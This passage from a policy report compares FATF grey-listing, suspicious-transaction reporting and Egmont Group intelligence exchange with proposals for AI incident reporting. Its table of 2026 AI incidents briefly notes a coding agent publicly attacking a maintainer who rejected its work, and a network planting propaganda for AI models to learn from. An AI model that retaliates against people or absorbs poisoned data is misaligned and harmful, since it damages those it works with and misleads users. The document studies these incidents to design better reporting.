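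The importer then has a reason to complain to the Kenyan government rather than to the FATF. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, found that businesses and civil society groups used the threat of economic harm to press governments into complying, and that governments used it to weaken domestic opposition to new laws. In the Philippines and Thailand, industry groups pushed for reform because they feared a listing.

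This arrangement also suits powerful governments. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) reviews a book by Julia Morse, the political scientist who has done most to develop this account of the lists. One of its points is that leaving the pressure to banks is politically easier for the United States than coercing other countries directly.

### Does a listing really drive money away?

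Researchers have had trouble finding the economic damage that most officials assume listing causes. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) offers the best-known evidence that banks move money out of listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran that analysis with more countries and got a different result. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an IMF working paper, covers investment as well as banking. Lagarda and Verastegui have since tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the bad news that preceded it.

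| Study | What it measures | Listed countries in the data | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, 2010–2015 | 10 | Down about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same | 47 | Down about 3%, not statistically distinguishable from zero |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows to 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Up to 42 | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
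| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows to 86 countries, 2000–2024 | 45 | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

Bank liabilities, in the first two rows, are roughly what a country's banks owe to foreigners, so a fall means foreigners have withdrawn deposits or loans. Morse compared each country's figures in the quarters when it was on a list with those when it was not, controlling for things like inflation and public debt. The analysis dropped observations that were missing data on at least one of these controls, which left only 10 of the 47 countries that the FATF listed at some point in the period.

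Case-Ruchala and Nance tested whether that mattered. They first removed the controls but kept the same 10 listed countries, and the fall was almost as large as before. When they then added the missing countries, the fall nearly vanished. The original result therefore seems to come from which countries had complete data. Listing may still cause a small loss, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%, but a loss as large as Morse's is unlikely. Testing without controls is also cruder, because a recession or a debt crisis could hide an effect or imitate one. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no clear effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds, which investors can sell much faster than they can unwind a bank loan.

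Kida and Paetzold had too many possible controls, so they used lasso, a machine-learning technique that selects the useful variables from a long list. They estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP when a country is grey-listed. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of GDP. The study measures each quarter's inflows against that quarter's GDP, so a fall of 7.6% lasting one quarter equals about 1.9% of a year's GDP. In the raw data, inflows drop sharply at the time of listing and then recover, which may mean that investors overreact at first.

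Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate, in the same unit, is between a sixth and a third as large. Their most persuasive test compares flows just before and just after the FATF publishes a decision. Inflows drop by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP, even though banks have usually known for months that the country was in trouble. After a country leaves the list, it regains only 40 to 70% of what it lost, possibly because banks are slower to reopen relationships than to close them. The data cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved through informal dealers or cryptocurrency, which would be a poor result for a system meant to track money.

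Other studies found smaller effects or none. Kida and Paetzold summarise a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, and another of 126 countries that found no change in bank inflows after listing. A study of payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but found no consistent change in the number they sent. Overall, the evidence suggests that grey-listing noticeably reduces the money coming into a country, but by far less than a financial crisis would.

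Governments may fear being listed more than the resulting damage justifies. Case-Ruchala and Nance quote an official in Germany's finance ministry who was adamant that the lists worked because countries feared financial harm. Asked for an example, he replied, "It's simply believed." Case-Ruchala and Nance also found that bank compliance staff had many other lists to consult, as well as commercial databases with details on individual customers. A judgment about a whole country is fairly crude by comparison.

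A false belief can still lead countries to change their laws. Morse also found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than others did, and Case-Ruchala and Nance do not dispute this. Listed countries lose some access to foreign money, but they also get a detailed plan, deadlines, regular visits from foreign experts and embarrassing headlines. Comparing listed with unlisted countries does not show which of these persuaded legislators.

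### Who gets listed, and who decides

The 18 countries now on the grey list include Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen. None of the 18 is a member of the FATF in its own right, although Kuwait has a link to it through the Gulf Cooperation Council. Critics conclude that the lists reflect power as much as money laundering. Al-Jarani, in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win*, objects to the burden that the whole system places on poorer states. Lagarda and Verastegui's results strengthen the complaint, because they found the fall in inflows concentrated in emerging and developing economies, which means the same listing hurts such a country more than it would hurt a rich one.

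This is partly because poor countries have weaker courts and fewer investigators, so they do badly in evaluations. But the trigger for review also favours large countries with one big gap. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, one way a country comes under review is by getting the lowest mark on at least six of 11 tests of effectiveness. A country with good police and well-supervised banks can leave its lawyers and estate agents almost unregulated without meeting that threshold.

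In October 2024 the FATF (2024) addressed some of this criticism. Among countries with poor evaluations, it now gives priority to its own members, to high-income countries with more than two banks, and to countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion (previously $5 billion). It generally won't review the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it may give those it does review a longer observation period. These changes are sensible but have had little time to work, since the new round of evaluations began only about a year ago. Powerful countries have sometimes been listed too, including South Africa, a full member, which the FATF added in 2023.

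In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own list of jurisdictions with weak money-laundering controls, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. Washington and Riyadh protested, and the EU's member governments unanimously rejected the list. Zerden treats the episode as a failure for the Commission. It suggests that a list survives only if the countries with the most financial weight will tolerate it, though it doesn't prove that the FATF's lists are biased.

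Another complaint is that most of the countries that follow the rules had no vote on them. The original 16 members wrote the recommendations, and today 40 members decide for more than 200 jurisdictions. The regional bodies attend the FATF's plenaries and carry out many of the evaluations, but they cannot block a decision. Many governments have their own reasons for keeping criminal money out. The standards are voluntary, but if a small country refuses to adopt them, its banks may be unable to send dollars.

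Russia is the hardest case. In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not put it on either list. The same plenary grey-listed South Africa and Nigeria, according to the official summary in Politicsweb's *South Africa "greylisted"* (2023). Ukraine has since lobbied unsuccessfully for Russia to be listed.

There is a respectable argument for leaving Russia off the lists, which are supposed to measure a country's defences against money laundering. Russia had done fairly well in its 2019 evaluation, and if members used the lists to punish an invasion, other countries would have less reason to accept them as technical judgements. However, the suspension was already a political act, and it took away Russia's seat rather than its access to banks. The decision also shows a limit of consensus. A few reluctant members can prevent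 a listing, so a country with allies among the members is much less likely to be listed.

### The lesson for AI incidents

The FATF's members agreed on rules among themselves and spent a decade checking one another before they pressed outsiders, who complied largely because they believed that access to foreign banks depended on it. For AI incidents, the first step would be an agreement among the few countries where the largest developers and cloud companies are based. It could settle what a warning to another government must contain, who sends it and where it goes. It would not need a treaty, and its members could revise it after the next unfamiliar incident. Whether access to AI could ever exert as much pressure as access to banks is a separate, harder question. The agreement should not copy the FATF's exclusion of everybody else, because countries that have affected systems but not the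 developer, as Australia and Austria did in 2026, know best what a useful warning would have said.

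## What must firms report, and what happens when they report too much or too little?

The FATF's rules are of little use unless banks notice dirty money and tell their national FIU about it in a confidential suspicious transaction report, called a suspicious activity report in the US. The FIU has nothing to work on if banks report too little, and it may miss the cases that matter if they report too much.

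### From an alert to a report

Suppose a florist in Ohio deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Tuesday and $9,700 on Thursday. American banks must file an automatic report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, and each of her deposits is just under that limit. The bank's software flags them. An analyst sees that she usually deposits about $2,000 a week and that Valentine's Day sales can't explain the increase, because it's the wrong time of year. The analyst writes a short account of what happened and why it looks odd, and the bank files it with FinCEN, the American FIU.

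Officials may read the report soon after it arrives. The IRS, the American tax agency, leads or takes part in review teams in 94 federal court districts. These teams meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to investigators. If officials don't read the report then, it stays in a database until someone searches for the florist's name. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies can run such searches.

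The analyst does not have to prove a crime or even know which one to suspect. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* quotes the British judge Lord Devlin, who in 1970 described suspicion as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". Suspicion can rest on things that no court would accept as evidence. The economist Előd Takáts explains in a 2006 draft of *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that American officials left the standard vague on purpose, because launderers had learned to stay below the $10,000 limit and would find an unwritten limit harder to avoid.

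A standard this low will produce mistakes. One American report wrongly pointed to Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. The FATF's recommendations therefore require a safe harbour, which protects a bank and its staff from liability if they report in good faith, even if no crime took place. If the florist had only sold her late uncle's motorcycles, she could not successfully sue the bank for reporting her.

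The bank also must not tell the customer about the report. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that this ban on tipping-off exists because she might destroy evidence, move the money or flee. But an innocent customer cannot contest a suspicion she doesn't know about. Banks have also been unsure how much they may say when they freeze or close an account, so in September 2026 five American agencies said in a joint statement that banks can discuss suspicious activity with a customer without breaching the confidentiality of a report.

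Banks can face large fines for failing to report suspicious transactions, but not for reporting innocent customers. In the mid-2000s, AmSouth Bank paid $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million for failing to file reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank. Regulators formally punish weak procedures rather than a single missing report, but Takáts notes that in practice they judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that later looked suspicious.

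### Sharing between banks

A more careful florist would spread her cash among three banks, so that none of them saw much. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, gives a safe harbour to financial institutions that voluntarily register and share information with one another to identify possible money laundering or terrorist financing.

On 12 June 2026 FinCEN published guidance that this protection extends to suspected fraud. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) explains that a bank needs only to suspect fraud, without identifying any stolen money, and can share information in real time, even with a bank that has no known connection to the customer. The U.S. Department of the Treasury gives examples of what banks may exchange, including security-camera footage, IP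 addresses and warnings about large transfers to a newly added payee. Banks may also file a joint report, but they still may not reveal a report to anyone else. A foreign bank can take part if it meets the programme's definition of a financial institution, but both countries' privacy laws still apply to it.

The guidance interprets the law without changing it. No court has tested whether the safe harbour covers fraud, and a later administration could rewrite the guidance. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, wants Congress to write the protection into law (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*).

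Sharing was growing even before the change. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) counted about 6,100 registered institutions and 48,223 suspicious activity reports that mentioned shared information. A year later there were over 7,200 institutions and about 65,500 such reports. But the number of institutions filing these reports stayed at about 1,690, so most registered firms' reports don't show that they used the programme. A safe harbour makes sharing possible but gives a bank little reason to spend time on a competitor's problem.

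### How more reports can carry less information

Missing a launderer can cost a bank millions, while a needless report takes an employee about an hour, so the bank is tempted to report anything it might later have to explain. Takáts (2011), the published version of the "crying wolf" article, models the consequences.

The model has one bank and one agency. If the bank pays to monitor its transfers, it sees a red flag on some of them, and the flag is usually right. The bank then decides which transfers to report, and the agency decides how hard to investigate. If the agency uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The agency can see which transfers the bank reported, but not how suspicious the bank was of each one.

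Take the agency's decision first. Let *q* be the share of launderers in a group of transfers, *G* the gain from catching one, and *I* the chance that the agency gets to the bottom of any transfer in the group. Investigating costs *kI*², so thoroughness becomes steadily more expensive. The agency does best when the extra gain, *qG*, equals the extra cost, 2*kI*. This gives

*I* = *qG* / 2*k*

In other words, the agency works harder on groups that contain more launderers.

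Now suppose the bank is looking at a transfer with no red flag. Reporting it costs *c*. The expected cost of silence is the chance that the transfer is laundering (*q*₀), times the chance that the agency finds out (*I*₀), times the fine (*F*). The bank will report even this unremarkable transfer once

*q*₀ × *I*₀ × *F* > *c*

If 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and a flag is right 90% of the time, it marks 90 of the 100 launderers but also 90 of the 900 honest customers. Half of the 180 flagged transfers are laundering, compared with 10 of the other 820. If *G*/2*k* is 1.6 and the bank reports only the flagged transfers, the agency has an 80% chance of determining whether each one is laundering, and it catches 72 launderers. It has a 2% chance with each of the other 820 and catches almost none of the launderers among them.

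If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the reports no longer help the agency choose which ones to investigate. The agency still successfully investigates about 160 transfers, but it has the same 16% chance with each, so it catches 16 launderers, exactly as many as it would with no reports.

The bank's behavior depends on the size of the fine. When the bank reports only flagged transfers, an unflagged one has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of leading to a fine. If a report costs $100, the bank therefore starts reporting everything once the fine exceeds about $420,000. The bank stops monitoring altogether if monitoring costs $2 a transfer and the fine is below about $11,400.

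| Fine for a missed launderer | What the bank does | Reports | Share that are laundering | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,400 | Does not monitor | 0 | – | 16 |
| $11,400 to $420,000 | Reports flagged transfers | 180 | 50% | 72 |
| Over $420,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 16 |

The example has no stable outcome when the fine is between $1,400 and $11,400. If the bank monitors, the agency largely ignores unreported transfers, which makes a fine so unlikely that the bank stops monitoring. The collapse at $420,000 is sudden only because each transfer is either flagged or not. With finer grades of suspicion, the bank would report progressively less suspicious transfers as the fine rose.

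Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report, which would raise *c* and make the bank more selective. Surprisingly, the model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The agency then has more to gain from each catch and investigates harder, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. Takáts concludes that the heavier fines after the PATRIOT Act may have been a mistake.

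The American evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. The number of reports banks filed rose every year from 1996 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks increasingly filed reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But the evidence covers only one country over a few years, and American investigators had other urgent work after September 2001, which may have contributed to the decline in prosecutions.

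Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This fits the model if Italian banks had been under too little pressure before the inspections. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) adds that a system that makes fewer errors may also deter fewer criminals, so accuracy isn't the only goal.

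The model's weakest assumption is that a report is a signal with no further detail. Real reports contain names, accounts and a written explanation, all of which investigators can search. A pointless report about the florist does little harm to a detective searching for somebody else, but more to a review team that reads new reports for leads. Flooding is therefore a bigger problem for a unit that has to spot trouble early than for one that mostly answers questions from the police.

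### How many reports does anyone use?

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and Britain's National Crime Agency received about 870,000 in the year to March 2024. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

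No comparable American share exists, because law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports. The congressional auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), pointed this out in 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). The partial figures give very different impressions:

- Only 11.7% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal branch opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a report from a bank or other business.
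- In 88.6% of them, however, the main suspect appeared in at least one such report.
- About 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports named someone under investigation in five large FBI programmes. That is roughly 0.4% of the total, though other agencies use the reports too, and some may become useful years later.

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) offers a harsher calculation in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*. The title is somewhat unfair, because most of the 28.7 million are automatic reports on large amounts of cash. The 275 is an estimate of the investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, and it covers only the IRS. Anthony makes a better underlying objection, that if reports mostly help after the police already suspect someone, the police could ask a judge for the bank records instead.

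The automatic reports are the clearest case of waste. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to look at about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023. That change would have removed at least 90% of the reports each year. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but needs to be updated.

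Banks seldom learn which of their reports were useful, which makes it hard for their analysts to improve their judgement. Bank representatives told GAO (2024) that they wanted more information about current threats and more advice on writing reports. Adams & Reese's *SAR quality over quantity*, a law firm's interview with an IRS investigator, describes reports that omit critical information or that banks didn't need to file. In March 2025 the IRS started a programme called CI-FIRST to give banks more feedback.

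### AI rules have the opposite problem

Laws on AI incidents mostly wait for confirmed grave harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined what such rules miss. They drew up their own criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, borrowing from health, finance, aviation and other fields, and then ran ten cases through them. The criteria form a sequence:

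1. **Causation.** Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's parameters leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. **Patterns.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
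5. **Harm.** Does it fall into a recognised category, and does it reach one of the top two of five levels of severity?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near misses.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The result is a decision to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. An incident is escalated if it causes severe harm that spreads across borders, or if it meets an immediate trigger, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An alert is for incidents that other countries should hear about or may need help with, but that don't call for a joint response.

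| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| Conversations with chatbots were linked to psychological harm, including deaths | Escalate |
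| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
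| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. They were harder to apply to the Grok images and the psychological harm, because one image or conversation rarely looks grave enough. Assessors escalated those two cases only after grouping many small harms together. Both results are less secure than the table suggests, because strict assessors might have stopped both cases. Gomez and colleagues say that the grouped harm passed the severity test, but also that neither case reached the required level in any single category of their scale.

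The ricin plot shows a different weakness. The assessors discarded it at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A bank would not need that kind of confirmation to report a customer, and victims of an AI incident, such as the wiki's moderator, will seldom have it.

Gomez and colleagues attribute under-detection in current rules to four design features. The most relevant to the events of 2026 is that reporting is required only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see that someone has stolen a model's parameters but not what the thief does with them. They argue for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. Global health rules already require countries to report a case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

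Another weakness is that the rules assess incidents one at a time. DORA, an EU regulation on digital resilience in finance, instead requires firms to add together computer failures with the same root cause.

Some thresholds are also impractical to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its logs whether it has infringed fundamental-rights law. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but they would not cover a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA sets more modest tests that a firm can check, such as whether a failure affected more than a tenth of its users or lasted over 24 hours.

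Some harms are hard to report as incidents because they never become a distinct event. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An incident-reporting rule would either be permanently triggered by these cases or miss them entirely. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and reporting an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously and set a limit above which they must report. There are still too few recorded incidents to establish a reliable baseline.

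Better triggers would not catch every incident. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a shorter account of the project, Gomez and Machado (2026) point out that journalists and intelligence agencies found some influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems.

A larger limitation of the test, clear from the experience of banks, is that ten well-documented cases can show what a set of criteria misses but not how many trivial reports it would produce in a year. The assessors also had to rely on their own judgement, with no independent answer to check it against. The immediate triggers still look promising for cases like those of 2026, which were not in the test. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of developer control, and the alleged attempt on RubyGems as a possible near miss.

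Developers see most of the early signs of AI incidents, but they have little incentive to share them. Heavy fines might change that, but they could also lead developers to flood regulators with reports or conceal incidents. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work both for punishing companies and for learning from them. In American aviation, the two are separate because voluntary safety reports go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can keep the names of people who report confidential.

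### The lesson for AI incidents

A reporting duty should have a few triggers that a developer can observe without waiting for harm, such as an agent entering a system without permission or a model's parameters leaving the company. Developers should be able to report before they have proved what happened. A safe harbour should protect developers when they report, but it should not excuse the incident. The penalty for not reporting should be large enough to make developers look for incidents, but not so large that they report every failed login. The AI incident unit should also tell developers what their reports achieved, which the financial system has often failed to do for banks.

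## How do national units pass secret information to one another?

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) often needs help from foreign counterparts to make sense of a bank's report, but it cannot order them to help. The units exchange confidential intelligence under rules they wrote themselves, and the strongest penalty for breaking those rules is exclusion from the exchange.

### One unit per country

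Each country has only one FIU. The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* reports 182 member units, up from 151 a decade earlier.

Of the 139 national units that answered a survey, 102 were administrative, 18 belonged to law enforcement, two were judicial and 17 were hybrids. An administrative unit, such as FinCEN in the US Treasury, analyses reports and leaves investigation to others. A police unit, such as the one in Britain's National Crime Agency, works alongside detectives, and a judicial unit works alongside prosecutors or courts. In the survey, 97 units could suspend a transaction, but only 22 carried out criminal investigations or prosecutions.

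A country can choose any of these types, but the unit must be operationally independent, meaning that it can decide which cases to analyse and whom to tell without a minister or police chief intervening. Suppose a French bank reports that the brother of a foreign finance minister has bought a villa with money from a state contract. The French unit is unlikely to send that report to a counterpart whose files that minister can read. The Egmont Group (2018) called independence essential to an FIU's effectiveness against corruption, and said it was among the most pressing issues for members with compliance problems.

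### Following a request from Madrid

Two sets of rules govern the exchange. Under the FATF's Recommendation 40, countries should make sure their authorities can cooperate "rapidly, constructively and effectively", both on request and unprompted. The full text, reproduced in *Recommendation 40* by CFATF, the FATF's Caribbean regional body, also covers police forces and financial supervisors. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) turn the recommendation into more detailed rules for FIUs. These principles bind members only because each unit chose to join.

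In the case of the Spanish restaurants that paid a trading company in Singapore for ovens that did not exist, the unit in Madrid has a report from a bank clerk. It should first check its own records, because a foreign name in a report is not enough reason to ask another country's unit for information. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, 2025), a guide for financial intelligence units, advises them to make a request only when a preliminary assessment suggests that the answer will help.

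Madrid then sends a request over the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted network that the members own jointly. The request names the restaurants and the trading company, lists the payments and describes the suspected drug dealing. Madrid must also explain the link to Singapore, why it is asking and, as far as possible, how it will use the answer. If it wants eight years of records, it has to justify the period. If it sends the same request to five other countries, it has to explain what connects all of them to the case. These rules are meant to prevent "fishing expeditions", such as a request for everything Singapore has on Spanish restaurant owners.

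Singapore should acknowledge the request and make the same enquiries it could make in a domestic case. The principles encourage it to send at least an interim, partial or negative reply within 30 business days. If Madrid marks the request as urgent and explains why, Singapore should try to meet Madrid's deadline.

Under the principles, Singapore can't refuse on the grounds that the case also involves tax, that its banks have a duty of secrecy, or that the two units are of different types. Legal privilege still protects what clients tell their lawyers. If Singapore is already investigating the trading company, it can refuse for that reason only if helping Madrid would impede the investigation.

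Singapore may also refuse if Madrid can't keep the information safe, if Madrid has a record of poor cooperation, or if there is no reciprocity. Reciprocity means that both units can obtain similar information and do share it. A unit that sends bank statements abroad but receives only company addresses in return may eventually stop sending them. Singapore has to justify any refusal.

### Who else may see the answer

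Suppose Singapore replies that the trading company lent the money to a man in Canada. Madrid may use this information only for the purpose it stated, and must protect it at least as well as similar information from Spanish sources. If other Spanish agencies can search Madrid's database, Madrid must store the answer so that only those with Singapore's permission can open it.

Madrid will want to pass the information to the Spanish drug police. If its request named them as recipients, it may assume that Singapore consents unless Singapore explicitly refuses. The members adopted this default in 2022 to help remove obstacles to exchange, and it can save a second round of messages. Singapore should refuse only if sharing would fall outside its money-laundering rules, could harm a criminal investigation, would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or of Singapore itself,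 or would conflict with fundamental principles of its law.

Madrid's request didn't mention the Canadian unit, so Madrid needs Singapore's permission before copying Singapore's answer into a new request to Canada. It would be quicker for Singapore to write to the Canadian unit unprompted, which the network calls a spontaneous disclosure. The recipient does not have to reply, but should try to give feedback if the information leads to a successful investigation or prosecution.

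FIUs now send more spontaneous disclosures than requests. In 2024, according to the Egmont Group's annual report, members sent 106,736 spontaneous disclosures to FIUs and other authorities abroad, compared with 22,625 requests to one another. The United Nations conventions on organised crime and corruption also give governments a legal basis for volunteering information about these crimes. The receiving country generally has to respect any conditions the sender attaches, but in its own court proceedings it may disclose information that helps to clear an accused person.

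The members received 22.6 million reports of suspicious or unusual transactions in the same year, so they sent about one request for every thousand reports. This ratio is only a rough guide, because one request can cover more than 50 people and companies, but it suggests that units mostly follow the advice not to send a request abroad about every foreign name.

### From intelligence to evidence

The Canadian unit finds the flat. Everyone involved now has a good idea of where the drug money went, but no court has anything it can use to confiscate the flat. The units have exchanged only intelligence. Investigators can use it to decide where to look, but its sender may not have agreed to its use in court.

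Evidence usually has to come through mutual legal assistance, the formal route between justice systems. A Spanish prosecutor or judge asks for bank records through a central authority, typically in the justice ministry. The central authority sends the request to its counterpart in Singapore. The authorities there check that the request meets Singapore's law and can then compel the bank to produce the records in a form that a court will accept. FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC's *International Co-operation on Money Laundering Detection, Investigation, and Prosecution Handbook* (2025) compares the two routes.

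| | Exchange between FIUs | Mutual legal assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence to guide an analysis or investigation | Admissible evidence; help with confiscation and extradition |
| Who contacts whom | One unit writes directly to the other | Central authorities write to each other, or requests go through diplomats |
| Powers | Whatever the unit can obtain without coercive measures | Coercive measures, such as an order for bank records |
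| Conditions | A stated reason and a link to the country | Legal thresholds, often including details of the underlying crime |
| Time | A reply of some kind within 30 business days, as a target; days to months in practice | Slower, with no worldwide target |

The handbook's comparison gives no figure for how much slower the formal route is. It is slower mainly because more authorities handle the request and it has to pass legal tests. Those tests protect people who may be innocent, since a foreign official is asking a court or ministry to make a bank hand over their records.

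Investigators do best when they use the fast route first. Once Singapore's unit has told Madrid which account matters, Madrid's prosecutor can ask for three months of records for that one account at one bank. Otherwise, the prosecutor might ask every bank in Singapore for records, or ask about the wrong company and not discover the mistake until a year later.

In joint analysis, a closer form of cooperation, several units work on one case together instead of trading questions. The FATF (2025) credits this approach with uncovering a €95 million laundering scheme across Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. The organisations chose to publicise this success, and all three countries belong to the EU, where units also share a network called FIU.net. The case shows that joint analysis can work between neighbours with similar laws, but it is weak evidence of how often exchange works elsewhere.

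### Disciplining members

The heads of the member units govern the Egmont Group and can warn, suspend or expel a member. The group has no court and can't fine anyone. Two cases from the 2010s show how these penalties work when a country's laws prevent its unit from following the group's rules.

Switzerland's unit, MROS, joined the Egmont Group of national units in 1998. Swiss secrecy law prevented it from giving foreign units account numbers, balances or transaction details, which are most of what they would want from Switzerland. In July 2011 the group declared this a breach of its principles and threatened to suspend MROS unless Switzerland took corrective action within a year. In a January 2012 announcement, *Combating Money Laundering*, the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged that MROS was the only one of the group's 127 members withholding information because of national secrecy law,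 and that several foreign units were refusing to share financial information with it in return.

The Swiss government drafted an amendment within six months of the warning. The Swiss People's Party opposed the whole bill, and several business associations objected to parts of it. As a concession, the revised draft barred MROS from handing original documents to foreign authorities. The bill went to parliament on 27 June 2012, just inside the deadline, according to a second announcement by the Swiss Federal Council. Besides the threat of suspension, the government faced new FATF standards, revised in February to stop secrecy laws from blocking such exchanges, and it worried about the reputation of Switzerland's financial market. The warning came first, though, and more than half of the respondents to the government's consultation explicitly supported the bill's aims, which included avoiding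 expulsion from the group.

Nigeria's unit shared information too freely at home. It was part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, an anti-corruption agency under the presidency. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, accused the commission of habitually leaking findings to try suspects in the media. In July 2017 the heads of the member units suspended Nigeria by consensus. The Egmont Group (2017) cited repeated failures to protect confidential information, including material from foreign units, and doubts about the Nigerian unit's independence from the commission.

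TheCable's *Buhari's anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria* reported that Nigeria faced expulsion if it did not give its unit legal autonomy by January 2018. It would then have lost access to other members' intelligence and found it harder to recover stolen public money from abroad. After Nigeria passed a new law, the Egmont Group reviewed the text and sent a team to visit the unit, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria back as an active member of Egmont Group*. The members lifted the suspension in September 2018, after nearly 15 months. At the same meeting they suspended El Salvador's unit, also over its independence.

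In both the Swiss and Nigerian cases, the group identified a specific defect that the government could fix by changing the law. Each country also wanted something from the network, which helped. A government with little interest in foreign intelligence, or with much to hide from its own investigators, would have less reason to give in.

### Russia

Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring, was once a prominent member. It won the group's annual prize for the best case at the meeting where the group suspended Nigeria, and one of its officials represented the Eurasian region.

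After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the other members of the Egmont Group restricted Russia's financial intelligence unit, Rosfinmonitoring, in two stages. In December 2022 they removed it from leadership posts and barred it from hosting meetings or attending them in person, according to the Egmont Group's *Chair's Statement in Response to the Russian Federation's Actions in Ukraine* (2022). These measures left its access to intelligence in place. On 18 October 2023 the members suspended it altogether, which effectively closed the secure network to it, according to the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *The Egmont Group of Financial Intelligence Units suspends russia's membership*.

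Yury Chikhanchin, the head of Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring, confirmed to President Vladimir Putin that it had lost its connection and was looking for other channels. Rosfinmonitoring calls the suspension political and without legal basis in *Suspending Russia's Egmont membership only helps criminal underbelly*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS.

This complaint has some force. The Egmont Group (2023), which describes itself as apolitical, said that trust had severely eroded because of Rosfinmonitoring's position on its government's actions and the way it had communicated. The statement does not identify a breach comparable to Swiss secrecy or the Nigerian leaks, or set out what Russia would have to change to return. But members of such a network have to be willing to send one another secrets, and it is hard to see why Ukraine's unit, for one, would have kept sending them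 to Rosfinmonitoring.

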